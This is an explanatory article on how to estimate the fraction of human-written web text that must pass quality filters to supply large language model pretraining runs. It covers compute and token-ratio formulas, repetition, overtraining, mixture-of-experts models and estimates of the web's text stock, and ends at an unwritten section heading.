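# The Share of High-Quality Digital Text Needed to Train Large Language Models

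## What the required share is and how it is calculated

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from what precedes it. It learns most of what it can use later during pretraining, when developers run an enormous body of text through the network, compare its prediction at each point with the actual next piece, and adjust the network to make that piece more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer is already in it. Any text can be used in principle, but developers discard most of what they collect because a cleaner selection usually produces a better model at the budgets they work with.

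Training runs keep growing, but the amount of human writing is finite. The required share is the fraction of that writing that must be good enough to train on for a given run to have enough text.

### Tokens, parameters and compute

Models read text in tokens, which are short words or parts of words. A token averages about 0.8 of an English word, according to *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022, revised 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI. A trillion tokens is therefore roughly 800 billion words. Developers split text with different tokenizers, so their counts are only approximately comparable. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes its own totals as close approximations for this reason.

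A model's size is its number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the network. Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) in the training run, usually approximated as 6 × parameters × tokens processed. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for comparing training sets, includes a setup with 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion tokens, which comes to 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOP. A developer with a fixed compute budget can use it to train a bigger model or to train on more tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the best model for that budget, commonly put at about 20 tokens per parameter. Many developers go well beyond that ratio, which is called overtraining, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Overtraining raises the demand for text.

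Token counts can refer to training tokens or unique tokens, and headlines rarely specify which. Training tokens are all the tokens processed during a training run, including repeats. Unique tokens are the tokens in the dataset, each counted once. Our World in Data (2026) measures dataset size in unique tokens. By the same logic, someone who learns bird species from 100 photos has 100 pieces of data, however often they review them. An epoch is one full pass over a dataset. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), for example, trained two models for four epochs on 570 billion unique tokens, which makes 2.28 trillion training tokens.

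### From a web page to a training dataset

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection prepared the training data for Beam, its open-weight model. Its engineers started with 245 billion web pages, some from outside suppliers and some from Common Crawl, a public archive of crawled pages. They extracted the readable text from each page's code and removed exact copies, which left 97 billion documents. They then sorted the documents into mathematics, code, science, other English and other languages, and completed the deduplication by removing near-copies within each group. Next they applied heuristic filters, which are fixed rules on measurable features such as document length. They also filtered every English-language group except mathematics with a classifier, a small model that scores quality. Finally, they mixed the remaining documents with source code and text recovered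 from PDFs, decided how often to repeat each source, and packed the result into sequences of 16,384 tokens. The finished mixture held 13.7 trillion unique tokens and the training run processed 23.8 trillion, an average of 1.73 epochs. The number of passes varied by source, and the run went through its code 2.32 times but used only about 70% of its multilingual web text.

### The formula

The calculation itself is short:

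required share = training tokens / (repetition multiplier × text stock)

The numerator is the number of training tokens the run would need if no data were repeated. This number depends on the compute budget and on how far the developer overtrains.

The repetition multiplier is the number of fresh tokens that one unique token is worth when a model trains on it several times. Villalobos and colleagues use the effective dataset size, which is the amount of fresh text that would produce an equally capable model in a single epoch. Dividing this by the number of unique tokens gives the multiplier. The multiplier stays close to the number of epochs for about the first four, then falls below it because the model learns less from each further epoch. After ten epochs, each unique token is worth clearly less than ten fresh ones.

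The text stock is all the human-written text in a stated pool. The pool could be a single crawl archive, everything a search engine indexes, or the whole web including private platforms. These pools differ in size by more than a factor of ten, so a required share is meaningless unless the pool is named.

Suppose a run needs 40 trillion training tokens, the multiplier is 4 and the stock is 200 trillion tokens. The run then needs 10 trillion unique tokens (40 trillion divided by 4), so 5% of the stock (10 trillion divided by 200 trillion) has to be good enough to use.

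An error in any of the three inputs carries over in full to the calculated share. Without repetition, the same run needs 20% of the stock. If the token requirement and the stock could each be half or double their stated figures, the share with repetition could be anywhere from 1.25% to 20%. The share can also exceed 100%, which means the stock is too small for the run even if no text is filtered out.

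### Required share, pass rate and best filtering rate

The required share describes a training run. People often confuse it with two other percentages that describe filters.

The pass rate is the fraction of a pool's tokens that a filter, or a whole pipeline, keeps. Anyone can measure it by running the filter and counting the tokens, without training a model. A filter leaves enough text when its pass rate is at least the required share. In the toy example, a filter with a pass rate of 8% leaves 16 trillion unique tokens, more than the 10 trillion the run needs. A filter with a pass rate of 2% leaves 4 trillion, which would be enough only if each of those tokens were worth ten fresh ones.

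*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) points out that the DCLM-Baseline dataset is too small for compute-optimal training of a trillion-parameter model, even with repetition. Li and colleagues filtered the dataset's 3.8 trillion tokens from a 240-trillion-token pool drawn from Common Crawl. By the formula, the model needs 20 trillion training tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, and a multiplier of 4 reduces that to 5 trillion unique tokens. That is 2.1% of the pool, while the filter kept 1.6%.

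The best filtering rate is the pass rate that gives the best model at a given compute budget. Researchers find it by filtering the same pool to several degrees of strictness, training models on each version and comparing them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) did this with the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of the Nemotron-CC dataset, ranking documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. The top 3% gave the best model at 10²⁰ FLOP, but according to the paper's fitted curves, the top 30% is better by 10²³ FLOP. The analysis assumes an unlimited supply of text at every setting, so the best rate it finds may require more text than exists. The paper notes that the top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains 630 billion tokens, while production models typically train on 15 trillion or more.

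If the best filtering rate is above the required share, the developer can filter as strictly as is best for the model and still have text left over. If the rate is below the required share, the developer has to loosen the filter, repeat the data more often, find a bigger pool or settle for a smaller run.

### Matching the denominators

All of these comparisons are invalid if the percentages refer to different pools of text, and published percentages very often do. Each stage of a pipeline processes only the text that the previous stage kept, so its pass rate has a smaller denominator.

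In a footnote, Villalobos and colleagues cite an experiment in which ordinary filters first cut raw Common Crawl text to 20% of its original size, and the best model then came from keeping half of the remainder. The share of the original text kept was therefore 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.10, or 10%. In the main text, however, they use this result to support a range of 10% to 40% of *deduplicated* web data, although the 10% is a share of the raw crawl. If deduplication removes half of a crawl, 10% of the crawl is 20% of the deduplicated text, so the bottom of their range may well be too low.

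The Beam figures show how far the denominators can drift apart. They cover the English-language web text, including mathematics, code and science.

| Stage | Tokens left (trillions) | Kept from previous stage | Kept from first row | 10% of this stage (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies removed, sorted by subject | 111.0 | – | 100% | 11.1 |
| Near-copies removed | 52.7 | 47% | 47% | 5.3 |
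| Heuristic filters applied | 19.5 | 37% | 18% | 2.0 |
| Classifier filters applied | 9.7 | 50% | 8.8% | 1.0 |

The final 9.7 trillion tokens are 50% of the text that entered the classifier stage and 8.8% of the text that entered the pipeline. A tenth of the text could therefore mean anything from 1 trillion to 11 trillion tokens, depending on the stage at which it is measured. Even the text in the first row is not raw, because the engineers had already removed copies, cutting 245 billion pages to 97 billion documents. If those copies were typical in length and language, the final 8.8% would be around 3.5% of the raw text.

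Li and colleagues describe the last step in building DCLM-Baseline as keeping the top 10% of documents that had already survived heuristic filters and deduplication. Applying that 10% to the original 240-trillion-token pool would be the same mistake, and would give 24 trillion tokens, over six times what the dataset contains. The 10% is also a share of documents, which vary in length, rather than of tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model whose developers cut 252.6 billion crawled documents to 38.7 billion. About 15% of the documents survived, but the share of tokens that survived could be noticeably higher or lower.

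The measured pass rate also depends on sample size. Mohri and colleagues put the pass rate of the DCLM-Baseline pipeline at about 1% in their introduction, but when they ran it on a random sample of 670 million tokens, it kept 2.1%. Part of the difference probably comes from deduplication, since a small random sample contains few copies to remove. The trillion-parameter run needs 2.1% of the pool, so the filter would leave barely enough text at the small-sample rate and too little at the full-pool rate of 1.6%. The full-pool rate is the right one to use because the run would draw its text from the full pool.

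In a summary of the revised paper, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate an "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens. This figure should not be used in the formula's denominator because it already excludes low-quality text and is scaled up for repetition. Multiplying it by a repetition multiplier would count repetition twice, and comparing the result with a filter's pass rate would count quality twice.

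### What "high quality" means

The formula gives the amount of high-quality text a training run needs, but it does not define quality, for which there is no agreed measure. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists sources usually considered high-quality (Wikipedia, books, patents, peer-reviewed articles) but says the term is not well defined for pretraining data. Villalobos and colleagues use a working definition they call fairly vague, in which one dataset is of higher quality than another if training on it gives better performance at a similar dataset size.

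That definition can be tested even if it is vague. Li and colleagues test it by holding the model and the training recipe fixed, changing only the data, and scoring the resulting models on 53 tasks. They found that human judgments of quality were of limited value for picking training text. Mixing Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and similar sources into a loosely filtered web dataset raised the score on their core tasks from 23.7 to 25.9, but mixing the same sources into DCLM-Baseline lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9. The models were fairly small, at around a billion parameters, but the results are a good reason not to assume that text from prestigious sources is better for training.

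Quality also depends on what the model is for. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* compares three filters that each kept the top 10% of the same pool. All three agreed on only 19% of their selections. Two of them agreed on 32% yet produced models with nearly identical scores. These two quite different selections were therefore about equally good, and together they covered well over 10% of the pool. A single filter's pass rate may thus understate how much usable text there is, although a model trained on the combined selection might not do as well.

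Reflection's engineers applied a standard set of heuristic filters that many other developers use to the mathematics, code and science pages in Beam's final dataset. The filters would have removed 80% to 88% of the tokens in each subject, about 1.8 trillion in all.

Some researchers have tried to put quality into the equations directly. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) proposes that a model's loss, its average prediction error, follows

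L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, Q a quality score for the data, and the remaining letters constants fitted to experiments. For a model of fixed size, the loss stays the same as long as D^β Q^γ does. If quality halves, the run needs 2^(γ/β) times as many tokens to end up in the same place. On this account a looser filter raises the pass rate and the required share together, because each token it lets through is worth somewhat less.

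A required share therefore always depends on the filter. "This run needs 5% of the pool" means 5% at the quality assumed in the token requirement, as judged by one particular way of ranking documents. This need not be the best 5%. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) argues that quality filtering helps mainly by removing bad text at scale, and that small, very select datasets are more useful for training the filter than for training the model, because they lack variety.

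## How many tokens a training run needs

The numerator of the required share is the number of training tokens, and for the largest runs nobody outside the developer knows it. Outsiders can often estimate the training compute, though, for instance from the number of chips and how long they ran. Two relations turn a compute figure into a token count. The first is the usual approximation for training compute,

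C = 6 × N × D

for N parameters and D training tokens. The 6 is the arithmetic per parameter and token: about 2 operations when the network makes its prediction, and about 4 more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter.

The second is the ratio of tokens to parameters, r = D/N. Replacing N with D/r gives C = 6D²/r, and so

D = √(rC/6)

At 20 tokens per parameter, D = √(20C/6), so the number of tokens needed grows only with the square root of compute. A run with a hundred times the compute needs ten times the tokens, because the model is also ten times larger.

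### Where the ratio of 20 comes from

Until 2022, developers mostly used extra compute to train bigger models. The standard advice, from a 2020 paper by Kaplan and colleagues, was to use a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as many tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, overturned that advice. They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and estimated the best split in three ways. First they took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute. Next they fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes at each, and located the size with the lowest loss. Finally they fitted an equation to all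 the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, and the other two terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too few tokens. The best number of tokens grows as a power of compute, and the three methods give exponents of 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. Kaplan and colleagues had estimated 0.27.

The team then tested the prediction on one large run. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, the team trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%. The familiar ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens divided by its 70 billion parameters. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the ratio as an empirical calibration based on real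 runs, not a number that follows directly from the fitted equation.

The table applies the ratio to four levels of compute. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. In December 2026, Our World in Data reported from Epoch AI's database that the highest estimate for any model was about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In 2024, Villalobos and colleagues expected the largest runs to reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2028.

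| Training compute (FLOP) | Example | Tokens at a ratio of 20 (trillions) | Parameters (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10²⁶ | Grok 4 (estimate) | 41 | 2.0 |
| 9.4 × 10²⁶ | GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 56 | 2.8 |
| 5 × 10²⁸ | Forecast for 2028 | 408 | 20 |
| 1 × 10²⁹ | Twice that forecast | 577 | 29 |

The 2028 date now looks slightly early. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At that pace, a developer starting from the GPT-6 Astra estimate would reach 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP around early 2029.

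The lower rows of the table extrapolate far beyond the tested range. Hoffmann and colleagues made similar projections, including 216.2 trillion tokens for a model with 10 trillion parameters, and the square-root formula comes within 4% of that figure. But their largest runs used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The first row is several hundred times larger than that, and the third is nearly 100,000 times larger. They had only two comparable runs at large scale, Gopher and Chinchilla. They also saw the best model size begin to fall below the straight-line trend at their higher budgets, which would mean that very large runs should use smaller models and more text than the table shows.

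### How well the ratio has held up

The three methods disagree more than their exponents suggest. For Gopher's compute budget, the first method gives an optimal model size of 67 billion parameters and the third gives 40 billion. Extrapolating the third method's figures to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP gives about 93 trillion tokens, more than twice the 41 trillion in the table.

Later work mostly removed this discrepancy. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, refitted the loss equation to the original data, using code from an earlier replication, and got a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter. They also found that the published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2% from those implied by the published model descriptions, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever counts they used. It fell by roughly 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase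 in compute, but the uncertainty is too large to draw a firm conclusion from this trend.

All of this reanalyzes the same experiments, so it shows that Hoffmann and colleagues' calculations were sound enough, but not whether 20 tokens per parameter is right for other models and other text. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule came from a different model family, optimizer, tokenizer and data mixture than its own experiments used, and that the best ratio for those experiments may not be 20.

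Other experiments have found different ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* reports about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two filtered web datasets, DCLM-RefinedWeb and Nemotron-CC. One reason could be that models learn more per token from cleaner text. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, cites a finding that the best ratio is lower on higher-quality data. If that is right, a stricter filter reduces both the number of tokens a run needs and the number available. The effect is probably small among the filters people use, because the first paper found similar ratios for all the selection methods it compared.

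*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) offers an explanation for why the ratio varies between datasets while the square-root growth does not. It proposes that both penalties in the loss equation shrink with the same exponent, one third:

L = E + c_N/N^(1/3) + c_D/D^(1/3)

The constants c_N and c_D depend on the model design and the data. For a fixed product of N and D, the loss is lowest when the two penalties are equal, which happens at D/N = (c_D/c_N)³. The best ratio of D to N is therefore the same at every budget, but a 26% increase in c_D/c_N doubles it.

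Whether the ratio stays constant as compute grows is still in dispute. *Neural Scaling Universality* finds square-root growth both in the Chinchilla data and in the data behind Farseer, a newer scaling law. A commenter on Vladimir Nesov's forum post *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031* instead takes Farseer as evidence that the best ratio is considerably higher above Chinchilla's level of compute, and notes that the older equation's errors are systematic rather than random. Nesov replies that the Farseer experiments stop at about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and that a roughly stable ratio is the safer assumption. A stable ratio seems the better default, but neither side has data within a factor of 100,000 of the compute used in today's largest runs.

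A moderate error in the ratio of tokens to parameters has a limited effect on the required share, because only the ratio's square root enters the formula. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a ratio of 10 gives 29 trillion tokens and a ratio of 40 gives 58 trillion.

### Overtraining

The compute-optimal ratio leaves out the compute needed to run the model after training. Each token that a finished model processes or generates takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third of what a training token takes. Running a model therefore uses more compute than training it once it has handled more than three times as many tokens as it was trained on. A popular model can pass that point, and its developer would then much prefer a smaller one. Mohri and colleagues, citing an analysis by Sardana and colleagues, give this as the reason for the current trend towards overtraining.

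At fixed compute, multiplying the ratio by k multiplies the tokens by √k and divides the parameters by √k. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP:

| Tokens per parameter | k | Training tokens (trillions) | Parameters (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 41 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 600 | 30 | 224 | 0.37 |

The square root applies only if compute stays fixed. If a developer fixes the model size instead, tokens and compute both grow by the full factor k. Villalobos and colleagues describe Meta's Llama 3-70B as overtrained by a factor of 10. It used about ten times as much text as a compute-optimal model of its size would have, but only about three times as much as a compute-optimal run with the same compute budget.

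The equation from *Neural Scaling Universality* also gives a rough price for overtraining. At the best ratio the two penalties are equal. Overtraining by a factor k at fixed compute divides the data penalty by k^(1/6) and multiplies the size penalty by the same amount, so their sum rises by a factor of

(k^(1/6) + k^(−1/6)) / 2

At five times the best ratio (k = 5), the sum of the two penalties rises by 3.6%. Because that sum is inversely proportional to the sixth root of compute, the developer can offset the increase with about 24% more compute. At 30 times the best ratio, offsetting the increase takes 2.5 times the compute, and at 100 times the best ratio, it takes five times the compute.

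Moderate overtraining therefore reduces total compute for a developer with many users. For example, a developer might have enough compute to train a compute-optimal model with 2 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. With 24% more training compute and 100 tokens per parameter, it could train an equally good model with half the parameters on 102 trillion tokens. The smaller model uses about 2 trillion fewer FLOP for every token it processes for users, which offsets the extra training compute after about 58 trillion tokens. A service with a billion users would reach that total once each of them had used 58,000 tokens, or about 46,000 words. However, training the smaller model takes two and a half times as much text.

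The most profitable amount of overtraining depends on how strongly demand for a model responds to its performance. Villalobos and colleagues built a simple model of an AI company's revenue and costs, and found that overtraining by up to 100 times could maximize profit. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, overtraining by 100 times would mean training a model of about 200 billion parameters on 408 trillion tokens.

### Mixture-of-experts models

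Hoffmann and colleagues derived their ratio from dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Most of the large open models of 2026 are mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small sub-networks called experts. A routing step sends each token to only a few of them. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for instance, each such layer routes a token to six of 384 experts, and one additional expert processes every token. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model has 1.6 trillion parameters in total, of which 49 billion are active on any one token.

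This makes "tokens per parameter" ambiguous. DeepSeek trained the model on 33 trillion tokens, which is 673 per active parameter and 21 per total parameter. Against the Chinchilla ratio of about 20, the model is overtrained more than thirtyfold by the first count but almost exactly matches the ratio by the second. The compute formula should use the active count, because idle experts do no arithmetic. But the idle experts' parameters still store information learned from other tokens, so 20 tokens per active parameter is too low a benchmark.

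Nesov gives approximate corrections, which he read from the charts of a research paper. If a model has 8 times as many total as active parameters, the best number of tokens per active parameter is about 3 times that of a dense model. At 30 times as many, it is about 6 times. Under the square-root formula, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 71 trillion tokens in the first case and 100 trillion in the second, compared with 41 trillion for a dense model. Nesov's own figures are higher because he uses 240 tokens per active parameter for the sparser design, which implies a dense ratio of 40. His corrections deserve less weight than the dense ratio because they are one forum author's readings of small-scale experiments.

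Nesov reads the same charts as showing that the two designs also match dense models trained with 3 or 6 times the compute. The two corrections cancel out. A mixture-of-experts model that matches a dense one with a third of the compute, at three times the ratio, needs exactly as many tokens, so the design saves compute but not text. Developers who use the saved compute to train a better model need more text than before.

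### What developers have disclosed

Several developers of open models publish their token counts. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describe two models from the chip company NVIDIA. The figure for the small Olmo model comes from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026), which lists 5.93 trillion tokens for the main stage of training and 0.15 trillion for a later one. In the table below, compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens, and the last column shows the formula's result for that compute at a ratio of 20.

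| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per active parameter | Compute (FLOP) | Tokens at a ratio of 20 (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,600 / 49 | 33 | 673 | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 / 13 | 32 | 2,462 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 / 55 | 20 | 364 | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 / 12 | 25 | 2,083 | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 |
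| Olmo 7B | 7 / 7 | 6.1 | 869 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 0.9 |

These runs all used 4 to 11 times as many tokens as the Chinchilla ratio suggests. Sparsity explains part of the gap, except for Olmo, which has no idle experts. With Nesov's sixfold correction for sparsity, the compute-optimal figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro rises from 5.7 trillion to about 14 trillion tokens, still less than half of what DeepSeek used. The rest of the gap looks like deliberate overtraining.

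The token counts also have little relation to compute. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained with nearly four times the compute of its smaller version but only 3% more tokens. NVIDIA trained its larger model on fewer tokens than its smaller one. These developers seem to assemble the best corpus they can, a few tens of trillions of tokens, and train models of several sizes on most or all of it. So for open models, the size of the corpus may predict the next run's token count better than the formula does.

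Not all of those tokens are fresh human writing. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 15 trillion tokens chosen for variety and then 5 trillion chosen for quality. Web text made up about 49% of the first phase and 38% of the second, or 9.3 trillion tokens in all. That total includes synthetic text, which is written by AI models and makes up two of the five categories of web text. The rest of the training data is code, mathematics, PDFs, academic and legal texts, other languages, and synthetic questions and answers.

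*Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes a corpus of about 19.7 trillion tokens. Upstage generated 4.5 trillion tokens for it with AI models, which would be 23% of the total if each appeared once. Synthetic text reached 64% of the mixture in the later phases. For Reflection's Beam model, at least 42% of the training tokens were repeats.

DeepSeek discloses much less about its mixture. *DeepSeek-V4* lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents such as scientific papers, but gives no amounts. The company's model card, DeepSeek (2026), distinguishes only between public and licensed data.

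A headline token count is thus an upper limit on the human-written text in a run, and it is often well above the actual amount. In the required-share formula, the repetition multiplier accounts for repeated text, but synthetic text must be subtracted from the numerator because the text stock does not contain it. Code belongs in the numerator only if the stock includes code repositories.

Adding up different developers' corpora does not show how much text the industry has found, because the corpora can overlap. *Motif 3* (2026) reports about 12.5 trillion training tokens, roughly 70% of them from datasets that NVIDIA has released publicly. That total is also not quite comparable with the others, since Motif's tokenizer merges some multi-word strings into single tokens and so produces fewer tokens for the same text.

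### The largest runs

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI do not publish exact token counts for their leading models. About half of the notable models in Epoch AI's database, including many of the newest leading models, also have no compute figure. Epoch AI estimates some undisclosed compute figures from the hardware or from what is known about the model and its data. If it lacks that information, it uses benchmark scores.

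These estimates have wide margins of error. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* explains that Epoch AI grades each one as confident, likely or speculative, with 90% intervals of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. The compute-optimal number of tokens scales with the square root of compute, so an error of a factor of 10 in compute becomes a factor of 3.2 in tokens. If GPT-6 Astra's compute estimate belongs in the middle grade, the 90% interval around its compute-optimal 56 trillion tokens runs from 18 to 177 trillion. The database also includes fine-tuning, the further training that follows pretraining, in total compute. If half of GPT-6 Astra's compute went into fine-tuning, the 56 trillion falls to 40 trillion.

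Overtraining, by contrast, raises the number of tokens, though outsiders can only guess by how much. At 100 tokens per active parameter, a pretraining run of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP takes 125 trillion tokens. At DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ratio of 673, the same run takes 325 trillion, about ten times the largest total in the table of open models. The leading developers may well stay nearer the lower figure, because a company with a hundred times DeepSeek's training compute cannot easily find ten times as much text.

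## How much human-written text exists and can be reached

The required share is a fraction of the total stock of text, but the web has no natural total. Behrendt (2022), in *Which percentage of the web is contained in common crawl?*, asked on Common Crawl's public forum how much of the web's text the archive holds. Henry Thompson of the University of Edinburgh replied that the question has no answer. Servers generate many pages on the fly from the date, the visitor's location and other request details, so the number of possible pages has no limit. An estimate has to count something narrower, such as the pages in a search index or the text people write.

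Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, contains 510 trillion tokens and that the whole web contains 3,100 trillion. Both figures include duplicates and junk, unlike Epoch AI's effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens.

### Counting pages

The estimate for the indexed web multiplies out as

text stock = web pages × bytes of text per page / bytes per token

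Multiplying 250 billion pages by 7,000 bytes per page and dividing by 4 bytes per token gives about 440 trillion tokens. The published estimate of 510 trillion is higher, probably because it is the median of a simulation that drew each input from a range. Its 95% interval runs from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

Nearly all of that spread comes from the page count, which is an estimate of the size of Google's index. The team picked 100 words, from very common to rare, and compared the share of documents containing each word in a large web sample with the number of results Google reports for it. If a word appears in 1% of the sample and Google reports 2.5 billion results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The 100 words gave a median estimate of 250 billion pages, with a 95% range of 100 to 1,200 billion. The ranges for the other two inputs are much narrower, at 6,100 to 8,200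 bytes per page and 2 to 5 bytes per token.

A recent crawl supports the figure of 7,000 bytes per page. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), the extracted text of that month's 2.14 billion pages takes up 5.84 tebibytes compressed, or about 3,000 bytes per page. Compression typically shrinks plain text to between a third and a half of its size, so the uncompressed text should average 6,000 to 9,000 bytes per page.

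The size of Google's index is a less certain input. The result counts came from Google's programming interface. The ordinary search page shows counts about half as large for the same words, and using those would halve the stock. An article that Villalobos and colleagues cite puts the index at 400 billion documents, which would raise the stock by 60%. Google also leaves out pages it considers too low in quality to list, so the index's size partly depends on what the company is willing to store. The team expects the index to match the size of the indexed web only to within a factor of 2 to 5.

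### Counting writers

The whole-web estimate is based on internet users rather than web pages. The team used user statistics from large platforms to estimate that people uploaded between 180 and 500 trillion tokens of text in 2024. They assumed that the average user has always written the same amount, scaled the 2024 figure by the number of internet users in each earlier year, and added up the years. The estimated total of 3,100 trillion tokens (95% interval 1,900 to 5,200 trillion) is roughly ten years of uploading at the 2024 rate.

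This interval is narrower than the one for the indexed web, but it is probably less reliable. An internet user in 2005 is unlikely to have written as much as one in 2024. The sum also doesn't subtract deleted text, although most of the broken-link studies the team cites find that 2% to 16% of links stop working each year.

The platform figures are rough too. To estimate how much text is behind logins, the team divided each platform's text by its share of global web traffic. Facebook's 100 trillion tokens and 3.6% of traffic imply a total of about 3,000 trillion, while Reddit's 0.6 trillion and 0.44% imply only 140 trillion. The geometric mean for four platforms was 760 trillion. The Reddit figure does not follow from its inputs, since the daily posts and comments in the paper come to about 5 billion tokens a year, not the stated 75 billion.

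Private messages could be an even larger source. Meta's messaging apps handled 100 billion messages a day in 2020, which the team converts to 165 trillion tokens a year and a stock of over a quadrillion tokens. The estimate is probably too low, because the team counts an average message of 5.66 words as 4.5 tokens. At 0.8 words per token, it should be about 7 tokens, which gives roughly 260 trillion tokens a year. For email, the team assumes that a tenth of all messages are unique and contain 50 words each, which adds 625 trillion tokens a year.

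No developer could train on all of this text, because several competing companies hold it and the people who wrote it never agreed to that use. Villalobos and colleagues call training on it a grave violation of privacy, and they expect social media text to be of lower quality than web pages. The 3,100 trillion is therefore best treated as an upper limit, and the indexed web is the more useful denominator.

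### Two counts of Common Crawl

Most open datasets come from Common Crawl, so its size matters more in practice than that of Google's index. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Common Crawl contains 130 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval of 100 to 260 trillion. Li and colleagues used only pages crawled before 2023 to build DCLM-Pool, the collection behind DCLM-Baseline, yet it contains 240 trillion tokens, nearly twice the estimate for the whole archive.

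| Count | Documents (billions) | Tokens per document | Total tokens (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and colleagues | 75 | 1,750 | 131 |
| DCLM-Pool | 200 | 1,200 | 240 |

The first row is a reconstruction, because the paper does not show the calculation behind its figure of 130 trillion tokens. Its appendix gives 75 billion unique web addresses for Common Crawl. At 7,000 bytes per address and 4 bytes per token, each address has 1,750 tokens, which makes about 131 trillion in total.

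The main difference is that DCLM-Pool counts a page again each time the crawler returned to it. Return visits are very common. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports that 479 million of the 2.10 billion pages in the June 2026 crawl had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. The other 77% were mostly repeat visits.

Paris, Çelikkanat and Foppiano (2026), of the Common Crawl Foundation, explain the pattern in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* with a model in which each crawl samples a changing population of sites. They measured how much pairs of crawls from 2020 to 2025 overlap and how quickly the number of distinct sites grows as crawls are combined. No model with a single, uniform population fitted both measurements. The best fit had a permanent core of about 40% of domains, which every crawl reaches, and a remainder that comes and goes. Adding up the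 crawls therefore counts the core sites dozens of times.

Stricter text extraction, by contrast, leaves less text. Li and colleagues extracted text from the original page code with a stricter tool than Common Crawl's own, which probably explains why their documents are about a third shorter. The missing text seems to have been mostly worthless. After the same heuristic filters, models trained on the stricter extraction scored 24.1 on the core tasks, against 20.7 for those trained on Common Crawl's version.

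The two counts also use different tokenizers, which makes little difference for English but can matter a lot in other languages. *Neurograf v1* (2026), a paper on a family of Romanian models, points out that a tokenizer built around English and one fitted to Romanian split the same Romanian document into substantially different numbers of tokens.

The repeat visits more than account for the gap, since DCLM-Pool has 2.7 times as many documents. Neither total is wrong, but they suit different uses. The 240 trillion total should be used with pass rates measured on DCLM-Pool, while 130 trillion is the better starting point for estimating the amount of distinct text. It is only approximate, because some addresses carry identical text and some pages had changed by the time the crawler returned. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives a rough figure of over 100 trillion tokens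 for the archive, which fits the lower total.

A compute-optimal training run at Grok 4's scale would use 41 trillion tokens. If no text is repeated, that is 8% of the indexed web, 17% of DCLM-Pool and 32% of the distinct text in Common Crawl.

### How fast the stock grows

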